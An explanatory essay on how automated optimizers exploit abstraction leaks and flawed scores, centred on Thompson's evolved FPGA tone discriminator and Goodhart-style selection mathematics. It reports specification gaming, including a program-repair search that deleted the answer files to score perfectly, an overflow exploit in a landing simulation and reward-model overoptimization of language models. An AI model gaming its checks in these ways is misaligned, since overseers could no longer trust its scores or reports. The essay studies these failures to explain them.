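# Abstraction leaks and unmodelled channels as a source of surprising optimizer solutions

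## Abstractions, what they leave out, and what a search sees

Engineers design most complicated systems using abstractions, which are simplified descriptions that keep some properties of a system and ignore the rest. In digital electronics, for example, the voltages on a chip vary continuously, but engineers treat them only as 0s and 1s. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have also designed systems with automated search procedures, which generate candidates, test them and keep the ones that score best. Some of the winning designs have relied on effects that the engineers' description left out, such as stray coupling between parts of a chip that no wire connects, or an arithmetic error in a simulator.

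### Digital logic and its conditions

The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) begin with an analog circuit that represents the brightness of each point in a picture as a voltage between 0 and 1 volt. The voltage passes through a chain of blocks, some of which copy it while others invert it (V becomes 1 − V). Because of small differences in manufacture and surroundings, a real copying block returns V + ε instead of exactly V. Later blocks cannot detect the error, because V + ε is also a valid value, the right one for a slightly different picture. The errors add up, so a longer chain gives a blurrier picture.

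Digital signalling removes the error at every step. A gate reads any input at or below a threshold V_IL as 0 and any input at or above a higher threshold V_IH as 1. Between the two lies a "forbidden zone", where the gate may give either reading, or a different one each time, or no valid output at all. Outputs have to meet tighter limits than inputs, so that

V_OL < V_IL < V_IH < V_OH,

where V_OL is the highest voltage a gate may send out as a 0 and V_OH the lowest it may send out as a 1. The gaps at either end are the noise margins. In one worked example the four thresholds are 0.5, 1, 3 and 3.5 volts. A 0 leaves the first gate at half a volt or less, can pick up another half volt of interference on the way, and still arrives as a 0.

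A gate that restores signals in this way needs gain, meaning that somewhere in the middle of its range, a small change in the input must produce a larger change in the output. Adrian Thompson, who evolved circuits on real chips at the University of Sussex in the 1990s, describes logic gates in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* as high-gain arrangements of a few transistors. He writes that in normal use the transistors are saturated, which means they sit at one end of their range or the other. Engineers call these two ends 0 and 1.

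Besides keeping voltages clean, designers must account for signals that take time to travel and can travel in loops. They therefore forbid loops in ordinary ("combinational") logic, whose output depends only on its present inputs. Anyone can then work out the value on every wire by going through the gates in order from input to output, a procedure that fails when there are loops. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) gives the simplest example of a loop, two inverters connected in a ring. The ring has two stable states, so it can store a bit. It also has a third, "metastable" state between them, where the voltages can in theory stay balanced forever but the slightest disturbance tips them into one of the stable states. Designers confine such loops to memory elements and keep those elements away from the balance point.

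The clock deals with the timing. After its inputs change, a block of logic may put out anything at all until its signals settle. Registers, which hold the state of the circuit, ignore this interval and take in a new value only at the rising edge of a shared clock signal. For every path from one register through some logic to the next, two inequalities must hold:

t_PD(register) + t_PD(logic) + t_setup ≤ t_clock

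t_CD(register) + t_CD(logic) ≥ t_hold

Here t_PD is the longest time a component takes to reach its new value, and t_CD is the shortest time it keeps its old one. The receiving register needs its input to be steady for t_setup before the clock edge and t_hold after it. When both inequalities hold, what the wires do between edges hardly matters, and a designer can treat time as a series of steps.

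So a chip handles 0s and 1s only when its circuits obey the rules about voltage, loops and timing. A circuit that breaks these rules still follows the physics of semiconductors and does something definite, but the truth tables cannot predict what. Designers know about the physical effects that the tables omit. MIT's list of noise sources includes voltage drops along conductors, coupling between neighbouring conductors, temperature, and differences between individual parts. Designers allow for these once, in the noise margins, and then leave them out of the logic.

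### Leaks, channels and scores

The substrate is the system that runs and whose behaviour is scored. For a circuit on a laboratory bench, it is the chip together with its power supply and the room temperature. The substrate can also be software. When an experimenter tests a walking robot only in simulation, the substrate is the simulator program, and the abstraction is the laws of mechanics that the program's author meant it to follow.

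An abstraction leak occurs when the substrate behaves in a way that the abstraction rules out or does not mention, as when a correct program runs slowly because of how the machine lays out its memory. The programmer Joel Spolsky popularized the phrase in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay on his website, Joel on Software, which states that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, the internet protocol that delivers messages complete and in order. TCP runs on top of IP, which guarantees neither, so TCP checks what arrives and requests anything missing again. This hides most network faults, but not a severed cable or the delays on an overloaded network. Spolsky also points out that reading a large two-dimensional array row by row is logically equivalent to reading it column by column, yet one order can take far longer because it causes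 vastly more page faults (interruptions while the machine fetches a block of memory that is not at hand).

Spolsky's law is a working programmer's unproven generalisation. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the complaint that it is "overly dogmatic", with the counterexample that software libraries for very large whole numbers give the same results whatever kind of multiplication the processor provides. The counterexample is sound for results, but such a library may well still leak through its running time, as the array does when it gives the same results in both directions but takes longer in one. Whether an abstraction leaks depends on what one measures, and this matters a good deal once the measuring is automatic.

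Some leaks occur through an unmodelled channel, which is a causal path between parts of a system, or between the system and its surroundings, that the designer's model omits. For example, a changing voltage on one conductor on a chip disturbs a conductor beside it, even though the two don't touch and the circuit diagram shows no connection between them. Computer security specialists call such channels side channels when they reveal secrets, and have long studied them.

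An optimizer is any procedure that generates candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones. Genetic algorithms produced most of the early cases. Sims (1994), in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, describes their usual cycle, in which the program uses strings of binary digits as instructions for building candidates, evaluates the candidates, copies, mutates and combines the strings behind the best ones, and repeats. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour by trial and error, is also an optimizer, and so is a language model that proposes programs for a test to filter. The score is the number that the optimizer is set up to raise, such as the number of tests a repaired program passes. Evolutionary researchers call it fitness, and reinforcement learning researchers call it reward. The evaluator is the instrument or program that runs a candidate and produces its score, such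 as the script that runs the tests and counts the passes. The substrate includes the evaluator and everything else that can affect the score.

### Two ways of choosing

A circuit designer has to predict what a circuit will do before it exists. Thompson points out that predicting this from the physics would require the coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in the device, at every stage of the design. Since nobody can work like that, designers break the system into parts that they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts may affect one another, and repeat the procedure at higher levels. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) describe strict synchronisation to a global clock as a similar simplification, which makes the hardware's behaviour easy to analyse.

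These restrictions also limit where a designer can look. Let X be every configuration that the hardware permits, and D the part of X that obeys the rules. Within D, the abstraction predicts a score for each design, and the prediction is usually close to what the hardware would do. For the rest of X, it gives a wrong prediction or none. Surprising solutions arise because a designer chooses from D using predicted scores, while an optimizer uses measured scores to choose from whatever part of X its encoding lets it reach, without using the abstraction.

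Thompson had argued this before his best-known result, a circuit that distinguished two tones partly through cells with no wired path to its output. In *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources*, he argued that evolution can explore a far larger space of circuits than designers can, and that designers use modules and clocks to keep the imperfections of their models from affecting overall behaviour. Designers avoid glitches, cross-talk, transients and metastability, but he suggested that artificial evolution could use all four, along with properties that no designer could know about, such as internal delays that cannot be observed from outside the chip.

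His argument was partly advocacy, since he wanted engineers to drop the restrictions and gain efficiency. It also needs two qualifications. First, human designers sometimes work with the physics directly. Thompson cites Carver Mead, whose analogue chips build on the natural behaviour of semiconductor structures. But Mead still needed a model of the silicon, though a richer one, whereas a search can work without one. Second, experimenters can restrict the search by writing an encoding that expresses only circuits that obey the rules, or by imposing a clock. The search then has little more freedom than a designer. Even then, a leak can occur inside D. Both ways of reading the array, for example, are legal programs.

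### A leak or a bad objective

Embarrassing search results often come from a misspecified objective, where the score rewards the wrong thing, rather than from a leak. If a solution would still score well were the designer's model of the system exactly true, the cause is usually the objective; otherwise, it is usually a leak.

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He scored those on land by their average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, and hoped to get limbs or something like a snake. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such stories that Sims co-authored, reports that he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

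The tall creatures would have done just as well if the simulator had followed Newton's laws exactly. When a thin upright pole of height h topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves sideways by about h/2, so its average speed over ten seconds is about h/20 per second. Doubling the height doubles the score, with no need for legs. The fault was in the score, which did not distinguish walking from falling. Sims therefore left the mechanics alone and changed the test, so that motion counted only after each creature had had time to use up the potential energy of its starting position.

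Repairing a score can create another gap of the same kind. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored creatures by the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures improved nearly tenfold with a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, so that the foot swung up. Exact mechanics would also have allowed this. Some of Sims's swimming creatures did exploit a leak, because they got their speed from errors in the simulator's integration of motion that exact mechanics would not have allowed.

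A "yes" to the question means the model is not at fault, but it does not by itself show that the objective is misspecified. For that, one must also know that the designer does not want what the objective rewards. In a case from the same collection, Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for the fastest gait of a six-legged robot under every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They expected no solution for the combination in which no foot ever touched it, but the search returned a robot that lay on its back and walked on its elbows. The gait was legitimate under both the model and the score, and the team was pleased to have it.

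Lehman and colleagues sort their 32 anecdotes into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging (the search exploits an unknown bug in software or hardware), solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and convergence with biology. The first group corresponds to bad objectives and the second to leaks. They suspect that misspecified fitness is the most common source of surprise, which is plausible. But they picked the 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as "greatest hits", so the group sizes don't show how often each kind of surprise occurs.

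The paper's groups also match this distinction only loosely. Its misspecified fitness group includes a program-repair system that got perfect scores when one of its candidates deleted the files holding the correct answers. The experimenters assumed that a candidate produces output and touches nothing else. If that had been true, the trick would have failed, so by the question above it is a leak. Thompson's circuit is grouped under exceeded expectations because it did perform its task. The groups are based on how a result compared with the experimenter's hopes, whereas the question above is about how the result got its score.

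The question can be hard to settle because it depends on what the designer's model was, and often nobody wrote that down. In another of the anecdotes, Kai Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved simulated agents that were supposed to learn, within a single lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison had always come in strict alternation, so a network could score perfectly by reversing its response to the last reward. This was a leak if the designers' model assumed that the order of presentation carried no information, since the order was then an unmodelled channel. But if their model was the program they had written, including the alternation, then the model was exactly true and the objective was at fault. The first reading seems closer to what they had in mind, since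 they solved the problem by randomizing the order and left the scoring unchanged.

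## Why selecting on measured scores finds the gaps

Given a designer's model, the measured score of any candidate x divides into two parts:

s(x) = m(x) + e(x)

Here m(x) is the score that the model predicts, and e(x) is the effect of everything the model omits. For a circuit on a chip, m follows from the truth tables, while e comes from things such as coupling, temperature and stray delays. For a simulated robot, m is the score that exact mechanics would give, and e comes from rounding, coarse time steps and bugs. Sometimes the model predicts no score, as with a circuit full of loops. We can then set m to the score the designer would expect, which is usually that of a circuit that does nothing useful.

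How a score divides into m and e depends on the model. A richer model, such as Mead's account of silicon, moves effects from e into m. A large e does not mean that something has gone wrong. When Thompson tried to evolve a circuit that could tell two tones apart using 100 logic cells and no clock, many people thought it was impossible. In their model, m was close to zero for every candidate, so nearly all of the final circuit's score was e.

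An optimizer selects only on s. A candidate that gains five points through m is as likely to be kept as one that gains five points through e, so selection tends to raise both. How much each rises depends on how m and e vary among the candidates.

### What a leak needs

Most omitted effects never help a search, because a leak has to meet three conditions before selection can use it.

A search can exploit a gap only if its candidates can reach it. Thompson's encoding controlled only the links between neighbouring cells, so no candidate could use any odd effects of the chip's longer wires, which spanned 4, 16 and 64 cells.

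Selection can act on an unmodelled effect only if the evaluator registers it. Every working circuit warms up slightly, but an instrument that measures only the output voltage detects the warming only if it changes that voltage.

Selection favours an unmodelled effect only if it raises the score. Stray coupling that helps one circuit will spoil another, and selection discards the spoiled one. Some changes don't affect the score. Late in Thompson's run, the best circuits swapped their outputs, going low for the tone that had previously made them go high. The score depended only on the size of the difference between the outputs for the two tones, so selection neither favoured nor opposed the swap.

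### A rare leak and many trials

Suppose that 1 candidate in 10,000 uses a certain leak. If a search draws n candidates independently, the chance that it meets the leak at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

The chance of finding the leak at least once is about 1% for 100 trials and 63% for 10,000. In 250,000 trials, the number in Thompson's run, the search would find the leak 25 times on average, and the chance of missing it is about 1 in 70 billion.

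An engineer who builds and tests twenty prototypes has about a 0.2% chance of finding the leak. The chance is even lower if no design that obeys the rules contains it.

The 1 in 10,000 figure can cover many flaws. A thousand flaws, each used by a different 1 in 10 million candidates, give the same total, and repairing any one of them leaves the chance almost unchanged.

### Many small effects

Meeting a leak once matters most when the leak is worth a lot. At the other extreme, e may be the sum of many small influences, each worth very little. Suppose that m and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero (measuring scores from the average candidate), and that their standard deviations are σm and σe. Then the expected contribution of the omitted effects to a score s is

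E[e | s] = s·σe² / (σm² + σe²).

The expected share of a score that comes from e equals e's share of the variance. If σm is 10 and σe is 5, that share is 25/125, or one fifth. The best of 100 independent candidates will score about 28, of which 5.6 comes from e. The best of 250,000 will score about 50, of which 10 comes from e and 40 from m. A longer search increases both, but the expected ratio of e to m stays at one to four.

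Decision analysts call a version of this the optimizer's curse, a name Smith and Winkler introduced in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. With 30 such options, it averages about 2. Expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some wrong simulation figures in the paper but confirmed this result.

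Thompson's experiment began with a small instance of the curse. Of his 50 random starting circuits, the one that scored highest did so only because of measurement noise, since it put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input.

Noise changes from one measurement to the next, so that first circuit's advantage would probably have vanished if Thompson had measured it again. A leak, however, is a real property of the substrate, so its effect persists through repeat measurements under the same conditions. The design loses that advantage later, when someone moves it to another chip or corrects the simulator.

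Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which treats each estimate as uncertain and shrinks it towards what one expected beforehand. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, likewise treats this kind of error as the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"). The correction is less helpful for leaks because it needs a value for σe, and a designer who has left an effect out of the model rarely has one. Multiplying every score by 0.8 also does not change the ranking, so the same candidate wins. The ranking changes only if the designer knows which candidates' scores are more doubtful.

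### Goodhart's law and its variants

The optimizer's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They call the normal case above "regressional" and argue that no inexact measure can avoid it.

"Extremal" failures occur when selection pushes a system into a region where the usual relation between measure and goal breaks down. For example, an analyst may fit a simple curve because the higher-order terms are small in the data, then select for values at which those terms are large. Similarly, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. "Causal" failures come from intervening in the system, as when a teacher raises test results by altering the marks. "Adversarial"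 failures require another agent with its own goals.

Leaks fit best under the extremal heading. Engineers check their models on the kinds of design that engineers build, and an optimizer then selects from other kinds. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes one extremal failure as a model that omits factors which dominate the system's behaviour after optimization, and this closely matches Thompson's circuit. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss an "ignored additional cause", which moves the measure but has no connection with the goal. An unmodelled channel can be such a cause. The repair program that deleted the files of correct answers is closer to the teacher who alters marks. None of these cases needs the adversarial mechanism, since a genetic algorithm has no goals beyond the score.

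### A few very large effects

The one-fifth share in the normal example stays fixed however long the search runs. This depends on the bell curve, where values far from the mean are extremely rare. The effects of leaks are often distributed differently. An overflow or a deleted file, for example, has no effect on most candidates and an enormous effect on a few.

If the leak that 1 candidate in 10,000 uses adds 100 points, and there are no other omitted effects, the standard deviation of e is only about 1. With m normal and its standard deviation 10, as before, the correlation between m and s across all candidates is 0.995. By the normal formula, e should make up about 1% of any score.

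In 100 trials the search will probably not find the leak, and the winner will have an m of about 25. In 10,000 trials the best candidate without the leak will have an m of about 38, but the search has a 63% chance of finding the leak. A candidate that uses the leak wins with a score of about 100. Its m is ordinary, and e makes up nearly all of its score. The longer search then yields a higher score but, by the designer's own model, a much worse design.

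With 250,000 trials, m recovers somewhat. About 25 candidates use the leak, and the best of them will have an m of about 20. The leak in the example has a fixed size, so when several candidates use it, m determines which of them scores highest.

There is no such recovery if the search can always find a larger e. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In the Pareto distribution, for example, the chance of exceeding x is (x_min/x)^α. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shows that the median of the best of K draws from this distribution is roughly x_min·(K/ln 2)^(1/α). With α = 3, going from 100 draws to 250,000 raises the typical best value from about 5 times the minimum to about 71 times. For a normal distribution, the same increase raises the best value only from about 2.5 standard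 deviations to about 4.5. If e is heavy-tailed and m is not, more of the gains therefore come from e as the search gets longer.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, modelled the measure as the goal plus an independent error and compared several combinations of distributions. When both the goal and the error were normal, the expected goal rose steadily as selection became stricter. With a bounded goal and an exponential error, it rose and then levelled off. With a bounded goal and a power-law error, it rose, fell sharply, and ended where it would have been without selection. They conclude that a high overall correlation between the measure and the goal offers little protection when the error follows a power law. Even at a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive.

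Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the unselected average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit instead. This is because a very high score most likely combines a huge error with an ordinary true value when the error is heavy-tailed, but a high error with a high true value when the tails are light.

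These results are about limits, but simulations show the same effect with modest numbers of trials. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tested best-of-N selection, drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. With normally distributed error, the winner's true value kept improving up to N = 512, the largest number tested. With error from heavier-tailed Student t distributions (2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom), the true value eventually declined at all six levels of correlation tested. It did not decline with 30 degrees of freedom, where the t distribution is close to normal.

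It is less clear how heavy the tail must be. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of the problem when scores are "sub-Weibull", a class that includes some tails heavier than exponential but excludes power laws. A cap on the score also limits e, but it does not exclude leaks, because a candidate that deletes the answer files can reach the cap.

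We have little evidence about which case applies in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers in place of human judges, and found distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. That is weak evidence about chips or physics simulators. My example of a rare leak worth 100 points seems a better guess for software faults, while the bell curve may suit ordinary variation between chips.

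### When the two parts are related

All of this has assumed that m and e are independent, and they often are not. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let them vary together. In the normal case with covariance c, the predicted part's share of a very high score becomes

(σm² + c) / (σm² + σe² + 2c),

which reduces to the earlier result when c = 0. With σm = 10, σe = 5 and c = 25, the share of m falls from 80% to 71%. They also constructed a case in which large errors tend to accompany low goals. There the goal sank towards its minimum as selection became stricter, and it sank faster when the error had a lighter tail. So the tail alone does not settle the outcome.

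Leaks can have this structure. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier in which candidates got perfect scores by braking so hard that a number overflowed and the program recorded a force of zero. Only candidates with a very bad m could use that leak.

An error in one parameter of a model can do similar damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated simple recommendation algorithms that differed only in the size of their adjustments, and scored them with a model that underestimated how far users' tastes would drift towards what they had already seen. Across 100,000 random settings, the measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. The best true score was 56,539.

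*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported that optimizing a language model hard against a reward model eventually makes its answers worse. This should not happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the answers' true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, though they allow that the reward models in the 2022 paper may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

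### Searches that breed their candidates

Real searches do not draw independent candidates either. In Thompson's experiment, the best circuit in each generation passed unchanged into the next, and the other 49 were offspring of highly ranked parents. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 of the 1,800 bits that specified a circuit. The population had become genetically similar before its scores began to rise. His 250,000 trials therefore explored far less than 250,000 independent draws would have. A population like this can spend a whole run in a region where a particular leak never occurs, in which case the rare-leak calculation overestimates the search's chance of finding that leak.

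After a search has found a leak, the calculation errs in the other direction. Offspring inherit most of their parents' bits, so they usually inherit the leak too. In Thompson's scheme, the top-ranked circuit could expect twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. At that rate, a useful leak can spread through a population of 50 in around ten generations if mutation does not break it. The leak, which began in 1 candidate in 10,000, is then present in nearly all of them, and the remaining trials test variations of it.

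Thompson's run tried only a tiny fraction of the possible circuits, so exhaustive search cannot explain the strange solution it found. Fifty candidates over 5,000 generations make 250,000 trials, while 1,800 bits allow 2^1800 configurations, or about 10^542. The run could not even have tested every circuit within three bits of a given one, since there are 1,800 ways to change one bit, about 1.6 million ways to change two, and about 970 million ways to change three.

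Such a search is narrowly limited by its encoding, its evaluator, its rules for producing offspring and the time available. Thompson's search took two to three weeks at about five seconds per trial. But unlike a designer, it isn't restricted to circuits that obey the design rules, so the tiny sample of circuits it tries isn't confined to those where e is small.

### Rewarded steps

Because a search tries so few candidates, it finds complicated leaks only if something guides it to them. If a leak requires 40 particular bits to have the right values, a random string has all 40 right about once in a trillion tries, so 250,000 independent trials would almost certainly miss it. But if each correct bit raises the score a little and selection keeps each improvement, a few thousand offspring are enough to set all 40 bits, since at 2.7 mutations per 1,800 bits, any given bit flips in about 1 offspring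 in 670. The leak and its final value are the same in both cases, but in the second, selection can reach it through gradual improvements in score.

Thompson ran into this problem in earlier experiments, which failed with an evaluator that checked only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1. His later evaluator averaged the output voltage over each tone, so a circuit that responded even slightly differently to the two tones scored slightly better than one that did not. He also warned that measurement noise must not hide these small improvements.

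Following improvements in score can also lead a search to a useless design. Thompson found that the averaging instrument responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so circuits that just copied their input to their output got a small positive score. The search got stuck on these circuits, so he adjusted the constants in the scoring formula until the circuits scored zero.

A search can find some leaks without gradual improvements in score, because a single lucky change is enough. The braking overflow turned up almost immediately, and the perfect scores from deleted answer files appeared suddenly after several generations. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution can often exploit a loophole more easily than it can achieve the intended result, which helps explain why searches often find the loophole first. If a leak needs many coordinated changes and gives no reward until the last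 one, a search may miss it through millions of trials. The exception is when the candidates come from something like a language model, which can use patterns learned in training to propose all the changes at once.

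## A digital chip used as an analogue device

Thompson's tone discriminator shows how a search can reach a complicated leak through small rewarded steps. He recorded how the circuit's output changed during the run, then took the finished circuit apart cell by cell. He later re-examined it with a colleague, Paul Layzell, and they explained most of how it works, but not how it measures time.

### The chip and the task

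The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA contains an array of simple logic cells and a memory whose bits set what each cell computes and where its inputs come from. Writing new bits to the memory turns the chip into a different circuit.

The XC6216 has 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell is linked to its four neighbours. Its function unit can compute any logical function of two inputs and some functions of three, while the cell passes another signal from one neighbour to another. These settings take 18 bits per cell, so a string of 1,800 bits describes the whole corner. All the chip's internal links run one way, so no string can damage the chip by joining two outputs together, and the search could try any string. Thompson fixed one input position and one output position before the run.

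The task was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, with the output going to 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, or with a resistor and capacitor to filter them, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal could run through all 100 cells in half a microsecond, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 100 microseconds.

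### The score and its first leak

The genetic algorithm recombined its 50 strings as well as mutating them. With a probability of 0.7, it cut two parent strings at the same point and joined the front of one to the back of the other.

For each trial, a desktop computer reset the chip, wrote the 1,800 bits and let the circuit run. A tone generator played five half-second bursts of each tone without gaps, in a random order that changed every time. During each burst an analogue integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, measured the circuit's output. The score was

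F = c · | k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz) |

where each i is the integrator's reading at the end of one burst, each sum covers the five bursts of one tone, and c is a constant that does not affect the ranking. The score therefore rises with the gap between the average output voltages for the two tones.

The constants k₁ and k₂ are 1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973. They differ because of the circuits that trapped the search by copying their input to their output. Such a circuit should score zero, since a square wave averages 2.5 volts at either frequency, but the ratio of the constants implies that the real integrator read about 0.7% higher for the slower tone. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, a copying circuit would have earned roughly a third of one percent of a perfect score. This was a leak in the evaluator, whose designer's model assumed that the integrator treated both frequencies alike. If it had, the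 formula would have worked without calibration.

### From copying to telling apart

After 220 generations the best circuit still did little more than copy its input, but a fast ripple had appeared on the high half of the wave. The ripple was too fast for the chip to switch fully between logic levels, so the voltage wavered slightly below the normal high level without reaching logic 0. A hundred generations later, the output also occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a brief time.

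By generation 650 the output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional low pulses, while the circuit still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100 the high output was almost perfectly steady. Such a circuit gets about half the maximum score, because its average output is 5 volts for one tone and 2.5 for the other. A higher score required a lower average output for the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,400 the search had achieved this, but the output for the 1 kHz tone was no longer steady. The waveforms were now very irregular, mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. An output that is high 80% of the time for one tone and 20% for the other gets 60% of the maximum, so an irregular circuit like this can outscore the steadier one from generation 1,100.

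Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A truth table gives a gate's output for inputs that have settled at 0 or 1. In this circuit the gates feed one another in loops with no clock, so a gate's output can change its own inputs a few nanoseconds later, before they have settled. The voltages can also lie between the two logic levels, which the table doesn't cover. The gates were acting as amplifiers whose voltages varied continuously in time, so reading their output as 1s and 0s doesn't explain how the circuit behaved.

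By generation 2,800 the output had reversed and was now low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. Its only visible fault was rapid glitching on the 10 kHz tone. At generation 3,500 it looked perfect in a photograph of the oscilloscope screen, though rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100. Nothing visible changed after that. The finished circuit switched cleanly between steady levels with no perceptible delay. Its output looked digital because the scoring required it, although the circuit had been built up from behaviour that was not digital.

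### Which cells matter

Thompson first looked for cells that, according to the circuit diagram, could not affect the output. He traced every path that led through wires and function units to the output, and erased everything else. He counted every input to a function unit as able to affect its result, even where it makes no difference in the truth table, because nobody knows exactly how these units behave in loops without a clock. Only about half of the cells and wires remained.

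He then tested which cells contributed to the circuit's performance. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its function output (held it at a constant 0 or 1) and tested the circuit again. If performance fell, the program removed the clamp. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell, so that the clamped set grew as large as possible. These tests were longer than those in the evolutionary run so that they could detect smaller losses. Even so, clamping some cells in the top-left corner one at a time had too little effect to detect, but clamping all of them noticeably harmed performance. For those cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes after each clamp, looking for occasional spikes.

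The functional part that remained had 32 cells. Some of them affected the behaviour although no chain of links connected them to the output, so they were missing from the pruned diagram. Thompson shaded these cells grey. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, although none of its neighbours used its function output. Two active signals of the working circuit passed straight across that cell, so it was physically very close to the parts that mattered.

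Thompson concluded that the grey cells must act on their immediate neighbours by some means other than the normal wires. He offered interaction through the shared power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling as conjectures. Retellings often omit this caution. On the discussion site Hacker News, the commenter rkagerer lists electromagnetic interference between unconnected cells among the effects the circuit used, as if it were a finding. The popular-history website Damn Interesting gives the number of working cells as 37. The blogger sowbug (2012), in *On the Origin of Circuits*, repeats the claim that the circuit stopped discriminating when Thompson disabled any one of five disconnected cells. That claim fits the bottom-right cell at best, and not the grey cells in the top-left corner.

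### What measures the time

Thompson and Layzell returned to the circuit to find out how it worked. They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate, drew the logic diagram, and divided it into three parts, A, B and C. Parts A and B contain loops, but they all stop working when the input is high. An AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 regardless of the other input, and a cascade of such gates brings both parts to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which supplies the output, is a loop that holds its value in the meantime.

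The circuit therefore does nothing during the high half of each cycle, which lasts 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. When the input falls, the circuit starts up again and reaches the correct output within 200 nanoseconds. Its response depends on how long the input was high, although as far as anyone can tell the circuit was completely inactive during that time. It also responds correctly to a single pulse, which the evolutionary run never tested.

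They found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell back to its resting level during the pulse. They routed at least one signal from each loop to a pin and saw no activity. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too short to see from outside, and it registered none. They then tried to reproduce the circuit in simulation and with separate chips. Neither version discriminated between the tones, even when they varied the simulation's delays and stray capacitances extensively.

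The strongest evidence came from the circuit's ancestors. The first circuit in the run to respond to frequency oscillated after each pulse, at one of two speeds depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits have identical logic diagrams and differ only in details such as where a cell takes an input that its function ignores. In the formula s = m + e, both had the same m, so the first step towards discrimination came entirely from e.

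In the final circuit, part A starts to oscillate when the input falls, in one of two patterns depending on the length of the pulse. The patterns differ in the first 100 nanoseconds, and parts B and C turn that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to simulate it. The stage depends critically on the delays along the links from A to B and C, and the grey cells all lie on those links or right beside them. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip. So the grey cells fine-tune some sensitive delays, although how they physically do this is less clear.

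Nobody has identified what carries information about the pulse's length across the inactive interval. Thompson and Layzell ruled out hidden circuit activity, metastability and the chip's heating of itself. They guessed, but did not confirm, that an unknown parasitic capacitance (a part of the chip that stores charge although nobody designed it to) slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. This timing is a larger puzzle than the disconnected cells that popular accounts emphasize, because the whole task depends on it, while those cells only adjust the circuit.

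Although partial, Thompson and Layzell's explanation helped them assess the circuit's long-term reliability. An unclocked circuit might work for days and then drift into different behaviour, which no five-second test would reveal. This circuit returns to the same fixed logic state in every high half-cycle, so they judged such long-term faults very unlikely.

### Heat, cold and a new place on the chip

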